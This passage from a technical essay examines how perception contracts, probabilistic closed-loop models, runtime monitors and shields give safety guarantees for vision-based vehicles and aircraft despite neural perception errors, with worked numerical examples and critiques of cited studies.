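A simulated car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The designers trained an inverse contract, which returns a set of possible true states for each perception output, on data from three hours of driving under 20 weather settings.

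1. From these states, keep the ones inside a set R from which the car can remain safe.
2. Choose the riskiest of them, meaning the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane.
3. Give the controller the values that belong to this state, instead of the original estimate.

Suppose the car ahead is 12 m away, perception estimates 20 m, and the inverse contract gives a range of 10 m to 25 m. The controller brakes as if the distance were 10 m, which is also safe at 12 m. If the range is 15 m to 25 m instead, it excludes the true distance. The controller then brakes as if it had 15 m, and the proof no longer applies.

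The inverse contract contained the true state for 91.2% of test data from scenarios outside its training set. Miao and colleagues then ran 54 driving scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With learned perception and no correction, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and restored safety in 33 of the other 45.

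Their published grid of results shows a large difference between the controllers.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception system and the same inverse contract, with 91.2% conformance, but their safety records were very different. The controllers may have steered the car into states with different violation rates, or some may have handled violations better.

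Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state was missing from the returned set in each, which violates the contract. They conclude that these violations caused the failures. This is plausible, but finding a violation in each log does not show that it caused the failure, because every unsafe run must contain one if the theorem's other assumptions hold.

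The recovered runs probably contained violations too. One published plot covers at least 280 time steps, and a run of that length would have about 25 violations at a rate of 8.8%. A better test would compare the number, size and timing of violations in the 33 recovered runs with those in the 12 failures.

Other assumptions could also have failed. The designers tuned the weights in the risk measure by trial and error, and if it ranks two states wrongly, a command that is safe for the chosen state may be unsafe for the true one. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose five kinds of extreme weather, so the 73% recovery rate does not estimate safety on ordinary roads. The correction lengthened the recovered trips by only 2.8% on average.

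### A guarantee for each run

The sum over steps is unnecessary if the designer controls the share of runs with any violation. When the sets are calibrated on whole runs, at most a share α of new runs contain a violation. Geng and colleagues prove that the vehicle then stays in its reachable sets for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. They use the argument above, that a state can lie outside its reachable set only if an earlier output broke its error bound.

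The most direct way to keep a safety claim is to make the contract hold over whole runs, but this can require larger sets. Suppose a pipeline's height errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A radius of 2.46σ gives 98.6% conformance per output. If errors are independent, 95% of runs with 1,000 outputs will contain no violation only if the radius is at least 4.05σ. That makes the sets 65% larger, and the correctness check may fail with them.

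If the error stays the same throughout each run, a radius of 1.96σ is enough for 95% of runs. Persistent errors are bad for the runs in which they occur, but they affect fewer runs. Calibration on whole runs covers errors whether or not they persist. Since many violations are harmless, α usually overestimates how often the vehicle becomes unsafe.

### Proofs that allow violations

One way to use this slack is to count only harmful outputs. Astorga and colleagues base their contracts on an invariant, a set of states that the system must never leave. For each sampled image, they used the optimization software Gurobi to check whether the controller, given the estimate from that image, could move the system out of the invariant from any state consistent with the true position and heading.

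If no output in a run is harmful in this sense, the system stays in the invariant, even if some outputs violate the contract. The sum over steps therefore also holds when the rate of harmful outputs replaces the violation rate. A correct contract excludes harmful outputs, so their rate is at most the violation rate. Testers could report both rates from the same labeled images.

A second kind of proof allows harmful outputs if they are brief and their effects fade. Let dₜ be the distance by which the state lies outside its reachable set. Suppose a designer can prove that a conforming output always shrinks this distance to at most λ times its old value, for some λ below 1, and that a violation adds at most b on top. With vₜ = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise,

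dₜ₊₁ ≤ λ · dₜ + b · vₜ.

A violation k steps before the latest output then contributes at most b · λᵏ to the distance. In an invented example, λ is 0.9, b is 1 m, and the reachable set is at least 3 m from the edge of the safe region.

- If every fourth output is a violation, the distance never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.9 m. The run is provably safe with 250 violations in 1,000 outputs.
- If four violations occur in a row, the bound is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.4 m. The proof fails with only four violations in 1,000 outputs.

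A violation rate of 25% can be acceptable while one of 0.4% is not. If violations were independent, the 1.4% violation rate measured for landing would produce four in a row in about one landing in 26,000, but glare that lasts for a whole landing would make four in a row almost certain.

Such a proof needs a contract that conforms outside the reachable sets too, so testers must sample states that a normal flight never visits. Lyapunov perception contracts, which force the tracking error to shrink, could provide λ. The constant b requires a limit on the damage from an arbitrary output. A hard cap on the yaw rate could provide that limit, because even a wildly wrong estimate could then turn the aircraft only slightly in one step.

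The conformance rate doesn't measure whether violations are far enough apart. To check this, a tester could take each recorded run, set d = 0 at the start, apply the formula at every step and record the largest distance. Applying the 3/n rule to these maxima would give an upper bound on the share of runs in which violations accumulate too far.

### Probabilistic models of the closed loop

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the fixed boundary between permitted and forbidden outputs with error rates. They measure how often a network makes each kind of error and calculate how these errors affect the closed-loop system.

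They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the center line of a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. They divided both into a few classes and compared the estimated class with the true one on 11,108 labeled images. This is their result for the heading.

| True class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 | Share correct |
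|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Overall, 70% of the heading estimates are correct. A contract that permitted only the true class would have a violation rate of 30%, and that rate summed over steps would exceed 1 after four steps.

The researchers instead turn each row into probabilities. For example, when the true class is 0, the model returns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. They combine these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The software PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the center line or turns more than 35 degrees.

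An invented example shows how much this can improve on the sum. Suppose an aircraft starts on the center line. Each correct estimate moves it one position back toward the line, each wrong one moves it one position outward, and the third position out is off the taxiway. If 1% of estimates are wrong, independently of each other, the aircraft takes an average of 100 steps to reach the first position, another 10,000 to reach the second, and about 990,000 more to reach the third.

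The chance of leaving the taxiway within 1,000 steps is about 0.1%, although a run has ten wrong estimates on average. The Markov chain takes into account that the controller corrects most errors before the next one occurs.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the same 1% arises because one run in 100 takes place in bad light, where every estimate is wrong. The table of errors is unchanged, so the model still gives 0.1%, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 1% of runs, ten times as often. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that their sample is drawn independently from it. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. They also treat errors in distance and heading as independent of each other.

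Sampling error also matters. In 2,101 images of class 1, the network never returned class 2, so this error has a probability of zero in the model. The 95% upper limit on its true probability is 0.14%, which could matter if the error is dangerous. The researchers therefore also use a tool called FACT, which turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final safety probability.

A later paper, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), builds the uncertainty into the model itself by calculating an interval for the detection probability in each group of states. It divides the permitted error probability by the number of groups. If every interval contains the true detection probability for its group, the model does not overstate safety.

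Error frequencies also change with lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark scenes. The published excerpt covers four of the possible estimates. In it, the network correctly classified the state with class 0 for both distance and heading in 964 of 1,056 bright cases, but only 499 of 1,147 dark ones. In the dark, the network most often returned the wrong heading class. A Markov chain built from the bright images would be badly wrong in dark scenes.

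The same paper divides a journey into scenarios. It looks for a condition on the aircraft's position at the start of a scenario that keeps the chance of failure during that scenario below ε. If the condition also holds at the start of the next scenario whenever no failure has occurred, the same bound applies there. The chance of a failure in n scenarios is then at most n · ε, which adds up the risk over a few scenarios instead of a thousand images.

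*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses the move to a new environment. The method uses labeled data from the new environment to calculate a Bayesian probability that the error rates there lie within the model's original intervals. The result is a nested claim, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 99% of runs.

Suppose the old interval for the rate of correct estimates in some state is 90% to 98%, and 46 of 50 new estimates are correct. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the new rate lies in the interval is only 58%. With 460 of 500 correct, it is 93%. Since all intervals have to hold at once, a model with many states needs a lot of new data. The paper reports that the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones, but the only tests were on an artificial Markov chain and the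 Mountain Car benchmark. A low probability does not mean the system is unsafe, since the new errors may be smaller than the old ones.

### Monitoring during operation

A monitor that detects violations in flight could let the aircraft abandon the approach before they cause harm. The chance of an unsafe run is then at most the expected number of undetected violations plus the chance that the fallback fails. With 14 violations per landing, a monitor that catches 99% of them leaves 0.14 undetected, which makes the bound usable but still weak.

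Without the true state, a monitor can't check an output against M(x), but it can check whether successive estimates are compatible with the aircraft's speed. At 10 m/s, an aircraft moves 2.3 m in 0.23 seconds, so a 20 m jump between two estimates must be an error. An estimate that drifts slowly or is off by a constant amount passes this test, even though long-lasting errors like these move the aircraft furthest from its path.

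Păsăreanu and colleagues add such a check to TaxiNet. The check uses rules extracted from the network to identify images on which the network is more likely to be accurate. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row.

In the model, each new image has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, independent of earlier failures. With a limit of three failures, the system would stop at 0.6% of steps, and so in almost every run of 1,000 steps. With a limit of seven, it would stop in about 0.6% of runs. But if the check fails because of glare, a new image taken a moment later will probably fail too, and more attempts won't help.

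Shields block any action that could be unsafe given the uncertainty about the state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves that, if the perception model is right, a shielded system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where βγ is the guaranteed probability of safety for one step. The paper notes that this bound can decay quickly. At 99.9% per step, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 99.9% safety over all 1,000 steps requires a failure probability of about one in a million per step.

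A shield may also find no action that is safe enough, even though the current state is not yet unsafe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* calls such a state "stuck". The chance of reaching a stuck state can't be bounded in general, so the paper's safety guarantee assumes that the agent never reaches one. A reliable missed approach could partly justify this assumption for a landing aircraft, but a car in dense traffic may have no comparable fallback.

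### Why a contract check is stricter than a safe run

In tests on instrumented vehicles, the true state is known, so a tester can either check the contract or watch whether the vehicle stays safe. Astorga and colleagues argue that the contract is the more demanding test. A safe run shows only that the outputs did no harm at that vehicle's speed and on that road. An output that satisfies the contract is harmless in every model state with the same true position and heading, including those with other speeds.

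In their example, a car drives in the rightmost of three lanes, close to the middle lane and pointing toward it. The network detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the car as being in the left lane and does not steer back to the right. At low speed, the car stays within the invariant, and a monitor that checks only the invariant reports no problem. At higher speed, the same mistake would take the car outside the invariant. The contract rejects the network's output in both cases.

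The argument is sound, but it applies only to the conditions in the model. The contracts that allow for different speeds cover only 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, and those for a constant 2.8 m/s provide no assurance about other speeds. Astorga and colleagues also mention wet roads, which the check covers only if the vehicle model accounts for skidding.

The contract check concerns the effect of an estimate the network has already produced. If an estimate conforms on a dry road, the same estimate would be harmless on a wet road that the model covers. This doesn't show that the network would produce that estimate on the wet road, because water changes the image as well as the grip of the tires, and the network may respond differently.

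Contract checks also provide more information per run than safety results alone. The 30 landings had no safety failures, so their safety results can't be used to compare light conditions or parts of the approach. The same landings had about 410 contract violations, which could show where perception is weakest before an aircraft leaves its boxes.
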